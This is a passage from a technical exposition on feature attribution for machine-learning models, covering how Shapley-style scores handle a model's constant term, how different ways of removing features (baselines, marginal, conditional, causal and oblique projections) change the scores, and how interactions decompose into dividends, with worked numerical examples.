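A result from Miroshnikov and colleagues puts overwriting and subtracting in the same family. They start with any linear scoring rule $h$ for cooperative games and look for every linear rule $\bar{h}$ that also handles unshifted games and agrees with $h$ on the cooperative ones. Let $e$ be the function that gives 1 to the empty coalition and 0 to all the others. Then $u = \tilde{u} + c\,e$, and linearity gives

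$$\bar{h}_i(u) = h_i(\tilde{u}) + \gamma_i\,c, \qquad \gamma_i = \bar{h}_i(e).$$

The original rule does not constrain $\gamma_i$, because $e$ is not a cooperative game. Each feature has one free number, and any choice of these numbers gives a valid extension.

Overwriting sets every $\gamma_i$ to 0, while applying the usual Shapley formula to $u$ sets every $\gamma_i$ to $-1/n$, so overwriting adds $c/n$ to each Shapley value. The Banzhaf value averages a feature's marginal contributions with equal weight on every coalition, and applying its formula to $u$ sets every $\gamma_i$ to $-1/2^{n-1}$. The effect of overwriting therefore depends on the rule. With 20 features, it adds $c/20$ to each Shapley value but only $c/524{,}288$ to each Banzhaf value.

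To choose among the extensions, Miroshnikov and colleagues call an extension "centered" if it gives every feature a score of 0 in a constant game, where every coalition, including the empty one, has the same worth. They prove that an extension is centered exactly when it amounts to subtracting $c$ from every coalition and then applying the original rule. This is because $u$ is $v$ plus a constant game, the extension is linear, and the constant game adds nothing to the scores.

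If the output stays the same whichever features are present, the features should get no credit. Among linear extensions, only the constant shift guarantees this. This is a stronger argument for the shift than the definition of a cooperative game, which is also satisfied by overwriting the empty coalition's value with zero.

The features' scores can also be made to account for the full 27. Under a linear extension of the Shapley value, the scores add up to $u(N) + c\sum_i \gamma_i$. The full prediction is $u(N) + c$, so the $\gamma_i$ must sum to 1. If the extension also treats the features symmetrically, each $\gamma_i$ is $1/n$. Overwriting is therefore the only symmetric linear extension of the Shapley value whose scores always add up to the full prediction, and it gives ignored features $c/n$ each. Reporting a base value also accounts for the full prediction, without crediting features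 that do nothing.

### What holds for every removal-based method

Gevaert and Saeys state the link between scores and games for all the methods in their framework, including ones that have nothing to do with Shapley values. They index the weights by the features that a method removes. If $\alpha_T^i$ is the weight for removing the set $T$ when scoring feature $i$, their Theorem 43 says that the score is

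$$m_i(x) = \sum_{S \subseteq N} \alpha_{N \setminus S}^{i}\,\big[v(S) + c\big].$$

This follows from one substitution. Removing $T$ leaves $S = N \setminus T$, so the explained quantity becomes $u(S) = v(S) + c$. The weight on coalition $S$, written $a_i(S)$ above, is therefore $\alpha_{N \setminus S}^{i}$. The same formula applies to scores given to groups of features.

Gevaert and Saeys call the theorem's consequence surprising because it covers methods that nobody designed as games, such as occlusion, LOCO and the tabular version of LIME. The algebra is unsurprising, since their definition of a removal-based method already requires a weighted sum of this kind, and most of the work is in showing that a method fits the definition. They also call any such weighted sum a "value", even if linearity is the only Shapley axiom it satisfies, so the theorem connects a method to a game without showing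 that the method divides the worth sensibly.

Their Proposition 46 identifies methods that can ignore the constant. It concerns the null players of the pointwise game. A method is internally consistent if it gives a null player a score of 0, and also gives 0 to every group containing it. Gevaert and Saeys prove that a method is internally consistent exactly when its scores are weighted sums of marginal contributions or, for groups, of the corresponding higher-order differences. For a pair $i$ and $j$, the difference is

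$$v(S \cup \{i,j\}) - v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S \cup \{j\}) + v(S).$$

It has two plus signs and two minus signs, so a constant cancels here too.

One direction of the proof is easy. If a feature never changes the worth, all its marginal contributions are zero, and so is any weighted sum of them.

For the other direction, let $S$ be a coalition without feature $i$, and suppose that $S$ and $S \cup \{i\}$ are worth 1 and every other coalition is worth 0. Adding feature $i$ never changes a coalition's worth, so a consistent method must score it 0. Its score is $a_i(S) + a_i(S \cup \{i\})$, so the two weights are equal and opposite. This holds for every $S$, so all the weights pair off, and each pair multiplies one marginal contribution.

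The argument assumes that some model produces each of these lists. With a fixed baseline, this is true whenever the input differs from the baseline in every feature, by van Batenburg's construction for turning any cooperative game into a model. Other removal operators can rule out some lists, so Gevaert and Saeys first extend the scoring rule to all possible lists, so that features without any effect still score 0.

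The subscripts in Proposition 46 need a correction. The marginal contribution of $i$ to $S$ includes the worth of $S \cup \{i\}$ with a plus sign, and the method evaluates that coalition by removing every feature outside it. The weight should therefore be $\alpha^{i}_{N \setminus (S \cup \{i\})}$, but the paper prints the equivalent of $\alpha^{i}_{S \cup \{i\}}$, the weight for removing $S \cup \{i\}$. The printed formula turns the Shapley values of the running example into −2, −12 and −10. For occlusion it gives −2, −6 and −4 instead of 2, 18 and 16, so flipping the signs would not fix it in general. The proposition holds with the corrected subscripts.

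Internal consistency is a stronger condition than cancellation. Suppose an analyst scores each feature by taking the model's output with that feature alone and subtracting the average of these outputs over all the features. The weights sum to zero, so the constant cancels. With the ignored fourth feature included, the outputs are 5, 9, 7 and 3, their average is 6, and the scores are −1, 3, 1 and −3. The ignored feature gets a negative score although it has no effect on the prediction, and feature 1 gets one although it raises the prediction.

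A failure of consistency isn't always a flaw, though. The group Shapley value measures the total effect of a set of features treated as a single player. The constant also cancels in this value, but a group that contains an ignored feature can still have a nonzero score because its other members contribute. Gevaert and Saeys point out that such a score is not meant to measure a pure interaction.

### Intercepts in LIME and KernelSHAP

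Some methods compute their scores by regression, which makes the weights harder to see. As Gevaert and Saeys describe it, LIME removes various sets of features from the input, records the model's output each time, fits a linear model to the results and uses its coefficients as the features' scores.

If the linear model has a free intercept, adding a constant to all the outputs changes the intercept by that amount and leaves the coefficients, and therefore these scores, unchanged. Without a free intercept, the coefficients have to absorb the constant.

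A least-squares fit to all eight coalitions of the running example, with equal weight on each, gives these results:

| Linear model | Worths used | Intercept | Coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
| With an intercept | $u$ | 0 | 2, 12, 10 |
| With an intercept | $v$ | −3 | 2, 12, 10 |
| Without an intercept | $u$ | none | 2, 12, 10 |
| Without an intercept | $v$ | none | 0.5, 10.5, 8.5 |

The third row matches the first two only because the best intercept for $u$ happens to be 0. The last row shows that, even after the shift, leaving out the intercept can change a regression's coefficients. LIME puts more weight on coalitions close to the full input, so its coefficients could differ from these, but the intercept would play the same role.

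The first row also shows that a fitted intercept can differ from SHAP's base value. The model outputs 3 when every feature is absent, while the linear fit predicts 0. With every feature present, the fit predicts 24 instead of 27. A linear model can't reproduce the product $x_2 x_3$ exactly, so least squares spreads the error over all the coalitions, including the empty one.

KernelSHAP, the regression method that Lundberg and Lee proposed for estimating Shapley values, doesn't allow an error at those two points. It gives a coalition of size $s$ the weight

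$$\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{s}\,s\,(n-s)},$$

which is infinite for the empty coalition and the full set. An infinite weight acts as an exact constraint, so $\varphi_0$ must equal $u(\emptyset)$ and the base value plus the scores must equal $u(N)$.

In the running example, this fixes $\varphi_0$ at 3 and makes the scores add up to 24. The other six coalitions each have weight 1/3, and the scores that fit them best under these constraints are 2, 12 and 10, the exact Shapley values. If someone sets $\varphi_0$ to 0 but keeps the unshifted outputs, the scores have to add up to 27. The same regression then returns 3, 13 and 11, which is the overwriting error again.

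### The core and strategic equivalence

The cancellation rule covers only weighted sums. Some ideas in game theory compare a coalition's worth with the scores of its members, and these can depend on the constant in other ways. The best-known example is the core, the set of divisions of the total that give every coalition at least its worth, so that no group of players would be better off on its own.

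In the running example, the core of the shifted game contains the Shapley values 2, 12 and 10. Any allocation in the core must give feature 1 at least 2, and features 2 and 3 together at least 22. These minimums add up to the full 24, so feature 1 gets exactly 2. Features 2 and 3 can split their 22 in any way that gives feature 2 at least 6 and feature 3 at least 4.

The unshifted worths have no core. The empty coalition alone rules it out, because its worth is 3 but its members' scores add up to 0. Even without the empty coalition, feature 1's score must be at least 5 and the other two features' scores must add up to at least 25. That makes at least 30, but all three scores must add up to 27. The minimums exceed the total because each of them includes the constant, while the total includes it only once.

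A negative constant has the opposite effect. If the model's output were 6 lower everywhere, $c$ would be −3 and the shifted game would be the same as before. The unshifted demands would be −1 for feature 1 and 19 for the other two together, out of a total of 21. That leaves 3 units of slack, so some divisions outside the core of the shifted game would satisfy the unshifted conditions.

Game theorists have a standard way of changing a game's starting point without disturbing its core like this. Two cooperative games $v$ and $w$ are strategically equivalent if

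$$w(S) = k\,v(S) + \sum_{i \in S} d_i$$

for some positive number $k$ and some fixed amount $d_i$ for each player. It is as if the players changed currency and each brought a private sum to the game. Every division in the core changes in the same way, and so do the Shapley values.

The constant shift changes the worth of every coalition by the same amount, including the empty one, whereas strategic equivalence adds $d_i$ for each member $i$ and so leaves the empty coalition unchanged. No choice of $d_i$ can reproduce the shift. For example, to match a shift that lowers every worth by 3, features 1 and 2 would each need $d_i = -3$, but that would lower the worth of the pair by 6.

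After the constant shift, we can also subtract from each coalition what its features are worth alone. Only two coalitions then have nonzero worth: features 2 and 3 together, and all three features. Both are worth 12, the amount that comes from the product. The Shapley values of this game are 0, 6 and 6, and adding back the individual worths of 2, 6 and 4 restores the shifted game's Shapley values of 2, 12 and 10. Without the constant shift, subtracting an amount for each feature would leave $u(\emptyset)$ at 3, because the empty coalition contains no features.

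### What to subtract, and when

The constant is the same for every coalition in one game, but it can differ between games. When the games explain the output, they all share one constant, so leaving it in a feature's score doesn't distort comparisons between inputs. In games on a loss, the constant varies with the label, so leaving it in can distort those comparisons.

At the input (3, 4, 5), the output is 5 when only feature 1 is present. If the score is minus the squared error, feature 1 scores −225 when the label is 20 and −25 when it is 10. The constants to subtract are −289 and −49, respectively, so the shifted scores are 64 and 24. Feature 1 therefore improves the prediction more when the label is 20, even though its unshifted score is much lower in that case.

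It can also matter whether one subtracts the average prediction from the worths or from the model itself, but the two give the same result when the game explains the model's output and removal averages over the data. Miroshnikov and colleagues prove this for every centered extension. Because of this equivalence, a programmer can shift the model once, before computing any worths.

The shortcut fails when the explained quantity is non-linear, such as the log-odds. The subtraction must then come last, as in Definition 40. The classifier from the previous section, whose features are worth 3 each in log-odds, shows what happens when we subtract earlier.

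Subtracting the empty coalition's probability before taking log-odds leaves 0 with no features, 0.251 with either one and 0.863 with both. The log-odds of these differences are minus infinity, −1.09 and 1.84. The empty coalition no longer has a finite worth, and each feature alone has a negative worth, so it appears to count against the prediction even though it raises the probability. If a feature lowered the probability, the difference would be negative and its log-odds would be undefined.

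## What it means to remove a feature

A trained model needs a value for every input, so a lender who wants to know what it would predict without an applicant's income has to substitute another value. The running example used a fixed baseline. Most of the alternatives take their substitutes from data, and they lead to different games when features are correlated, as income and debt usually are.

### Six ways to simulate absence

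In the formulas below, $x_S$ denotes the input's actual values for the features in coalition $S$, $\bar S$ is the set of removed features, and $X$ is a random case from the population the model is used on. The quantity being explained is the model's output.

| Removal | Unshifted worth $u(S)$ | Constant $c$ |
|---|---|---|
| Single baseline $b$ | $f(x_S, b_{\bar S})$ | $f(b)$ |
| Joint marginal | $\mathbb{E}[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})]$ | $\mathbb{E}[f(X)]$, the average prediction |
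| Product of marginals | $\mathbb{E}[f(x_S, X'_{\bar S})]$, with each feature of $X'$ drawn separately | $\mathbb{E}[f(X')]$ |
| Conditional | $\mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$ | $\mathbb{E}[f(X)]$ |
| Causal intervention | $\mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)]$ | $\mathbb{E}[f(X)]$ |
| Retraining | $f_S(x_S)$, with $f_S$ trained on the columns in $S$ | Output of a model trained on no columns |

Using a single baseline means assuming that some set of values represents absence. Black pixels might represent absence in an image, but an income of zero is a real and worrying income, so a baseline of zero compares the applicant with somebody who earns nothing.

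For the joint marginal, one replaces the removed features with their values from a single row of data, runs the model, and averages the outputs over many rows. The removed features keep their correlations with each other but lose any correlation with the features that stayed. This assumes that the rows are the right comparison group. A lender who uses only approved applicants as rows will get different scores from one who uses all applicants.

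The product of marginals takes each removed feature's value from a different row, which also breaks the correlations among the removed features, so its constant can differ from the average prediction. For example, if $f = x_1 x_2$ and both features are standard normal (mean 0, variance 1) with correlation $\sigma$, the average prediction is $\sigma$, but the constant for the product of marginals is 0. Štrumbelj and Kononenko's uniform averaging also ignores how common each value is.

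Conditional removal averages the model's output only over cases that match the input on the features in $S$. This requires estimating such averages, which is hard with many features.

The $do$ in the causal version comes from Judea Pearl's work on causality. It means setting the features in $S$ to the given values and letting the effects spread to the other features. Computing the causal version requires a causal graph, a diagram of which features influence which. When $S$ is empty, no feature is set, so the constant is again the average prediction.

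Retraining means fitting a new model for every coalition. Without any columns, the model can only output a single number, which under squared error is the average label in the training data. Gevaert and Saeys note that scores obtained by retraining describe the learning algorithm more than any one trained model. A valid removal operator must leave the function unchanged when it removes nothing, so retraining on all the columns must reproduce the original model.

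Retraining and conditional removal give the same result in an ideal case. Suppose the full model predicts the average label given all the features. Averaging its predictions over the cases that match $x_S$ then gives the average label given $x_S$, which is what a model using only $S$ is trained to predict. Covert and colleagues prove that several ways of removing features approximate conditional removal.

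SHAP corresponds to more than one row of the table. Lundberg and Lee defined it with conditional expectations, but KernelSHAP uses the joint marginal, and TreeSHAP, a version for tree models, approximates the conditional distribution from the structure of the trees. Two sets of SHAP values for the same prediction can therefore come from different games.

### Marginal removal as an average of baselines

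The joint marginal is closely related to the single baseline. Each row $z$ of the data can serve as a baseline and has its own game, with worths $u_z(S) = f(x_S, z_{\bar S})$. The marginal worth is the average of these:

$$u(S) = \mathbb{E}_z\big[f(x_S, z_{\bar S})\big] = \mathbb{E}_z\big[u_z(S)\big].$$

The constants average in the same way, so the shifted worths do too. Because Shapley values are linear, a feature's marginal Shapley value is the average of its Shapley values over all the baselines. Gevaert and Saeys credit this observation to Merrick and Taly (2020).

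We can check this on the running example, $f = x_1 + x_2 + x_2 x_3$ at (3, 4, 5), with a tiny dataset that has two equally likely rows, (1, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 0):

| Removal | Constant | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (1, 1, 1) | 3 | 2 | 12 | 10 |
| Baseline (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 3 | 14 | 10 |
| Joint marginal | 1.5 | 2.5 | 13 | 10 |
| Product of marginals | 1.25 | 2.5 | 13.125 | 10.125 |

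The third row is the average of the first two. The fourth is also an average over baselines, but its baselines include combinations such as (0, 0, 1) that never occur in the data. The constants differ because the product $x_2 x_3$ averages 1/2 over the real data rows and 1/4 over the recombined ones.

An average can hide a lot of variation. If an applicant's income scores +20 against half of the rows and −20 against the other half, its marginal score is 0, the same as for a feature the model ignores. The scores for separate baselines would show the difference.

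The identity holds when the game explains the model's output. It fails if one averages before taking log-odds. It also fails for conditional removal, where the pool of substitutes depends on which features are present. In the two-row dataset, conditional removal can't be computed, because no row has $x_1 = 3$ and so there is nothing to average.

### Credit for a feature the model ignores

Researchers are divided over a case with two features and the model $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$. Let both features be standard normal with correlation $\sigma$, and take the input (0, 1). The expected value of $X_1$ given $X_2 = x_2$ is then $\sigma x_2$.

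| Features present | Conditional $u(S)$ | Marginal $u(S)$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | $\sigma$ | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 0 |

Under marginal removal, every worth is 0 and both features score 0. Under conditional removal, the Shapley values are

$$\varphi_1 = \tfrac12(0 - 0) + \tfrac12(0 - \sigma) = -\tfrac{\sigma}{2}, \qquad \varphi_2 = \tfrac12(\sigma - 0) + \tfrac12(0 - 0) = +\tfrac{\sigma}{2}.$$

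Feature 2 gets a nonzero score although the model never uses it. If the correlation is 0.8, learning that $x_2 = 1$ raises the expected output from 0 to 0.8, and learning that $x_1 = 0$ brings it back down. Feature 2's score is half of the rise, and feature 1's score is half of the fall.

Gevaert and Saeys use this example to show that the null player axiom doesn't protect against such scores. Feature 2 is irrelevant to the model, but it isn't a null player, because adding it to the empty coalition changes the coalition's worth. Their point is right, but the $-\sigma/2$ that their preprint gives as feature 2's score is feature 1's score. In the calculation, they subtract the worth of feature 2 alone, where their definition subtracts the worth of feature 1 alone.

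Correlation can also create an interaction in a model that only adds. Take $f = x_1 + x_2$ with the same two features. Feature 1 alone is worth $x_1 + \sigma x_1$ under conditional removal, because knowing $x_1$ also tells us something about $x_2$. Feature 2 alone is worth $x_2 + \sigma x_2$, and the pair is worth $x_1 + x_2$. The interaction is therefore

$$(x_1 + x_2) - (1+\sigma)x_1 - (1+\sigma)x_2 = -\sigma(x_1 + x_2).$$

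With a correlation of 0.5 at the input (1, 1), each feature is worth 1.5 alone, but the two are worth only 2 together because the information they provide overlaps. This interaction depends on the input and vanishes at points such as (1, −1). Under marginal removal, it is zero everywhere. The preprint again differs, incorrectly giving a constant interaction of $\sigma$, because it gives the worth of feature 1 alone as $x_1 - \sigma/2$.

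### The case for marginal removal

The Shapley axioms apply only once the game is fixed, so they can't determine which of these games to use. Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier (2025) argue in *Beyond Shapley Values* that a good scoring rule can't make up for a badly chosen worth. The choice of game has to be justified by the purpose of the explanation.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, trace the disagreement to a confusion between two kinds of probability that Pearl distinguishes. Observing that an applicant has a high $x_2$ is evidence about their $x_1$, but entering a high $x_2$ into the model is not, and it doesn't change the value entered for $x_1$. If an explanation is about how the model responds to its inputs, the second kind of probability is relevant, and the removed features should keep their ordinary distribution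 whatever values the others take. Janzing and colleagues conclude that features should be removed by unconditional averaging, contrary to SHAP's theoretical justification. Parts of the SHAP software already did this, because they used unconditional averages to approximate conditional ones. On this view, other researchers who later tried to improve the approximation made a correct method worse.

Sundararajan and Najmi reached a similar position in 2019 using a version of the dummy axiom. It requires a feature to score 0 if changing it never changes the model's output, whatever the values of the other features. Marginal removal satisfies this axiom, since replacing an ignored feature leaves every output the same. Conditional removal violates it, as the example $f = x_1$ shows.

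Because of this failure, the scores depend on which features someone lists as players. In the example, feature 1 scores 0 if it is the only player. If feature 2 is also a player, feature 1's score becomes $-\sigma/2$, even though the model and the applicant are the same.

The terms for the two kinds of removal are misleading. Many papers call marginal removal "interventional" and conditional removal "observational", although marginal removal needs no causal graph of the features. Papers are also inconsistent about which earlier work used which kind. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) cites Frye and colleagues for the interventional version and Datta and colleagues for the observational one, while *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) does the reverse. Chen and colleagues seem to be right, because QII, Datta and colleagues'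 method, uses the product of marginals.

### The case for conditional removal

Marginal removal also has a serious problem. Splicing one person's values into another person's row can produce someone who couldn't exist, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of repayment history. Frye and colleagues objected that the model then has to be evaluated on "impossible data points". The model wasn't trained on such cases, so its output for them may be arbitrary.

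How much this can matter is easiest to see when two features are always equal. Suppose $x_1 = x_2$ in every real case, and compare the models $f = x_1$ and $g = 11x_1 - 10x_2$. They make the same prediction for everybody. At the input (2, 2), with both features averaging 0, the scores are:

| Model | Marginal scores | Conditional scores |
|---|---|---|
| $f = x_1$ | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |
| $g = 11x_1 - 10x_2$ | 22, −20 | 1, 1 |

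The marginal scores for $g$ are large and nearly cancel, and they reflect behaviour that has never affected a real prediction. The conditional scores are the same for both models. Conditional averages involve only cases that occur, so any two models that agree on all such cases have the same conditional game.

Whether that is a merit depends on the question. If a data-entry error or a change in the population breaks the relationship between the two features, $g$ will make wild predictions and $f$ won't. A developer checking for this risk would want the marginal scores. A scientist who treats the model as a summary of the data has no reason to care which formula produced the predictions.

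Covert and colleagues also show that conditional removal is the only choice consistent with the standard probability axioms. If $u(S)$ is the prediction of somebody who knows only the features in $S$, it should equal the average of the predictions that person might make after learning another feature. Conditional expectations have this property, but marginal averages don't. In the model $f = x_1$, somebody who knows that $x_2 = 1$ predicts 0 under marginal removal, although the model's outputs average $\sigma$ over inputs with $x_2 = 1$. This is a good argument if a worth is meant to be a prediction from partial information. It is weaker against Janzing and colleagues, who treat removal as something done to the model's inputs.

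Another method, JBSHAP, keeps a baseline but multiplies each output by the probability of the spliced input, so that impossible inputs contribute nothing. The formula Gevaert and Saeys give for it doesn't meet their own second condition. With no features removed, it returns $f(x)$ times the probability of $x$, so the scores divide up that product instead of the prediction. If two applicants had the same prediction, the product would be smaller for the one with the rarer profile.

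### Estimating what matching cases would look like

Sundararajan and Najmi considered using cases in a dataset that match an applicant exactly. With many features, few or no cases do, and Chen and colleagues note that this approach often gives zero probability to plausible cases.

Suppose the applicant is in the dataset and every value in every column is unique. Any single feature then identifies the applicant's row. After the shift, every non-empty coalition is worth $f(x) - c$ and each of the $n$ features scores $(f(x) - c)/n$, whatever the model is, so the game contains no information about the features.

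Practical estimates therefore depend on assumptions about the data. Chen and colleagues list several approaches. Mase and colleagues count similar rows as matches, Aas and colleagues draw the missing values from a fitted normal distribution or a related model, and Frye and colleagues train a neural network to generate them. Each approach defines a somewhat different game, so an odd conditional score may come from the estimate of the data distribution rather than the model being explained.

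Chen and colleagues worked out the case of a linear model with normally distributed features. The part of the computation that grows exponentially with the number of features doesn't depend on the input, so it only has to be done once, and each prediction then takes little computation to explain. They tested their sampling version on $f = x_1 + 2x_2 + 3x_3$ at (1, 1, 1). With independent features, the scores are 1, 2 and 3 under either kind of removal. If features 2 and 3 have correlation $\rho$, the exact conditional scores are 1, $2 + \rho/2$ and $3 - \rho/2$, so the scores of the two correlated features both approach 2.5 as $\rho$ approaches 1. The estimates needed more samples to converge when the correlation was stronger.

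### Tests on health, loan and gene data

Chen and colleagues argue that the right choice depends on whether one wants to be "true to the model" or "true to the data". They support this with three examples, all using linear or logistic models.

The first uses a US health survey of 25,535 people to predict death within five years. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model on age, income ratio, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index (BMI). Marginal removal gave BMI a score of zero. When they listed BMI as a fifth feature under conditional removal, it received a substantial score and the other four scores shrank. They suggest this could help detect bias, because a model can rely on a sensitive attribute through its correlates even after someone removes that attribute from the data. They concede that a simple correlation analysis can also find these correlates.

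In the second example, they trained a logistic regression to predict default on loans from the lending site LendingClub. For each applicant, they ranked the features once by marginal and once by conditional Shapley value. They then replaced up to ten features with their averages, in ranked order, and recorded how far the predicted log-odds of default fell. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking than with the conditional one.

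The experiment's design nearly guarantees this result. In a linear model, a feature's marginal Shapley value is its weight times its distance from the average. Setting the feature to its average lowers the log-odds by exactly this amount, so no other ranking could do better on this test. The experiment does show that the two rankings differ enough to matter on real loan data. It is weaker evidence about what would help an applicant, because people usually can't change one feature and hold the rest fixed. Paying off a debt reduces savings, and a new job changes both income and length of employment.

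The third example favours conditional removal. Chen and colleagues used gene activity data from patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, picked 40 of 1,000 genes at random, and simulated a drug response as the sum of those 40 plus noise. They fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to keep only one feature from each correlated group, and ranked the genes by the average size of their Shapley values. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes than the marginal one, and both did better than chance. When the lasso drops one of the 40 genes and keeps a correlated gene instead, marginal removal gives the dropped gene no credit, but conditional removal gives it some.

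A follow-up weakens the case for conditional removal even here. Chen and colleagues fitted an elastic net, a linear model that spreads its weights over correlated features, and found that marginal removal then worked about as well as conditional removal with the lasso. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, whereas estimating the conditional quantities took six hours on a 2018 laptop. A scientist who is free to choose the model may find it easier to change the model than the explanation, but an auditor of somebody else's model doesn't have that option.

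The marginal approach suits the loan applicant, who is asking about the lender's model. An explanation that attributes the decision to a feature the model never used would lead them to fix the wrong thing. Chen and colleagues say the marginal approach also suits most uses of explainable AI.

### Bringing in causes

The choice between marginal and conditional removal treats all correlation alike. A causal graph distinguishes its sources, and this can decide whether feature 2 deserves credit in the model $f = x_1$. Take the input (0, 1) again and three possible explanations of the correlation:

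| Why the features are correlated | Expected output after setting $x_2 = 1$ | Score of feature 1 | Score of feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 2 causes feature 1 | $\sigma$ | $-\sigma/2$ | $+\sigma/2$ |
| Feature 1 causes feature 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A third factor causes both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Causal removal gives the conditional scores in the first case and the marginal scores in the other two. For example, if a model uses only income and education raises income, education gets credit for the part of income it produces. If home size rises with income because income pays for the home, home size gets no credit in the same model. The data could look identical in all three cases, so no amount of data could distinguish them without assumptions about causes.

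*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes this kind of game and also splits each score into a direct part, which comes from the feature's own input to the model, and an indirect part, which comes from its effect on other features. In the example, feature 2's $\sigma/2$ is entirely indirect. Telling an applicant this seems better than reporting a zero or an unexplained $\sigma/2$. The method can also use graphs that don't specify the causal relations within some groups of features, which matters because few lenders could draw a complete graph.

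Frye and colleagues instead accounted for causes in the scoring rule. Their asymmetric Shapley values keep conditional removal but average only over orders in which causes enter before their effects. If feature 2 causes feature 1, the only order left is feature 2 followed by feature 1, so feature 2 scores $\sigma$ and feature 1 scores $-\sigma$, twice their scores in the table. Two methods with the same causal assumptions can therefore give a cause different amounts of credit.

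### Oblique projections

More recently, *Hoeffding decomposition of black-box models with dependent inputs* (Il Idrissi, Bousquet and colleagues, 2023) tries to use only cases that occur and still give no credit to features the model ignores. Conditional expectation is an orthogonal projection, meaning that it gives the function of the features in $S$ closest to the model's output in mean squared error. The paper replaces it with an oblique projection, which moves to the same set of functions at a different angle.

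Oblique removal gets its angle from writing the model as a sum of components, one for each group of features. Each group's component must be uncorrelated with every function of a smaller group within it. Removing features means deleting every component that involves any of them and keeping the others unchanged. Il Idrissi and colleagues prove that the components are unique if no group of features exactly determines a feature outside it and if the dependence between groups stays below a limit, expressed through a matrix of correlations. They also prove that oblique and conditional removal coincide only when the features are independent.

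For $f = x_1$, the only component is $x_1$. Removing feature 1 deletes that component, so feature 2 alone has value 0 and its score is 0, however correlated the two features are. Any feature the model ignores also scores 0, because the model has a decomposition without that feature and the decomposition is unique. For $f = x_1 + x_2$, the interaction between the two features also disappears.

The 2025 review by Il Idrissi and colleagues recommends oblique projections and illustrates them with $f = x_1 + x_2 + x_1x_2$, again for correlated standard normal features. It reports scores of $x_1 + x_1x_2/2$ for feature 1 and $x_2 + x_1x_2/2$ for feature 2, neither of which depends on the correlation, and calls these scores more faithful to the model's formula than the conditional scores.

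These values don't follow from the 2023 definition. Every component except the constant averages to zero, so the constant has to be the average prediction, which is $\sigma$. The scores should then add up to $f(x) - \sigma$, but the printed ones add up to $f(x)$. Working from the definition, the component for the pair can't simply be $x_1x_2$, because that product is correlated with $x_1^2$ and $x_2^2$. Some of it has to move to the single features, and the score of feature 1 becomes

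$$\varphi_1 = x_1 + \frac{x_1x_2}{2} - \frac{\sigma}{2} + \frac{\sigma\,(x_1^2 - x_2^2)}{2(1+\sigma^2)}.$$

The score of feature 2 is the same with the two features swapped. With a correlation of 0.5 at the input (2, 1), where the model outputs 5, the methods compare as follows:

| Removal | Constant | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 0.5 | 3.75 | 0.75 |
| Oblique | 0.5 | 3.35 | 1.15 |
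| Joint marginal | 0.5 | 2.75 | 1.75 |
| Product of marginals | 0 | 3 | 2 |

The review gives scores of 3 and 2 for oblique projections at this point, but these are the product-of-marginals scores. The actual oblique scores here lie between the conditional and joint marginal scores. The proposal therefore keeps its advantage for features the model ignores and for models that only add features, but when a model multiplies correlated features, their correlation still affects the scores.

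The assumption about features that determine one another also excludes some ordinary datasets. A lender's table might have columns for card debt, other debt and total debt, and any two of these determine the third. The models $x_1$ and $11x_1 - 10x_2$ with identical features are excluded for the same reason. They give the same output on every real case, so there is no fact about which features are used. There is also no standard way yet to estimate oblique projections from data. One can fit a conditional expectation by minimising squared error, and the 2023 paper leaves open whether a constrained version of that problem would work for oblique projections.

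## Interactions: splitting the game into separate effects

Oblique removal starts with a model's components and deletes those that involve a removed feature. We can also start with the worths of a pointwise game and work out the components that produce them. In the running example, one such component is the extra 12 that features 2 and 3 produce together.

### Dividends

The dividend of a coalition is the part of its worth that none of its smaller coalitions accounts for. A single feature's dividend is simply its worth. For a larger coalition $S$, we subtract the dividends of all the smaller coalitions inside it:

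$$d(S) = v(S) - \sum_{T \subsetneq S} d(T).$$

Working through this size by size gives a formula in terms of the worths alone, which adds and subtracts them by inclusion and exclusion:

$$d(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|}\, v(T).$$

The dividend of features 2 and 3 together is 22 − 6 − 4 + 0 = 12. For all three features together, it is 24 − (8 + 6 + 22) + (2 + 6 + 4) − 0 = 0. Features 1, 2 and 3 alone have dividends of 2, 6 and 4, and the other two pairs have dividends of 0.

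Adding up the dividends of a coalition and all the smaller ones inside it gives back its worth. Dividends are therefore the weights on the unanimity games in the uniqueness proof for the Shapley value. Each member of a coalition $R$ gets $1/|R|$ of its unanimity game, so

$$\varphi_i = \sum_{R \ni i} \frac{d(R)}{|R|}.$$

The Shapley value splits every dividend equally among the features that produce it. Feature 1 therefore gets its own dividend of 2, feature 2 gets 6 + 12/2 = 12, and feature 3 gets 4 + 12/2 = 10.

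The same formula works on the unshifted worths. The empty coalition then has a dividend of $c = 3$ instead of 0. All the other dividends stay the same, because for any non-empty coalition the formula has as many plus signs as minus signs, so the constant cancels.

Replacing the empty coalition's worth with zero distorts the dividends more than it did the Shapley values. It changes the dividend of every nonempty coalition by 3, up for coalitions of odd size and down for those of even size. Feature 1 then has a dividend of −3 with each of features 2 and 3, although it interacts with neither.

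### The model as a sum of functions

When the game explains the model's output, each dividend is the value at $x$ of a function that uses only that coalition's features. With the baseline (1, 1, 1), the running example becomes

$$f(x) = 3 + (x_1 - 1) + 2(x_2 - 1) + (x_3 - 1) + (x_2 - 1)(x_3 - 1).$$

At (3, 4, 5), the terms are 3, 2, 6, 4 and 12. The first is the constant $c$, a function of no features, and the others are the nonzero dividends. The functions are the same for every input, so this one formula gives the game at any input.

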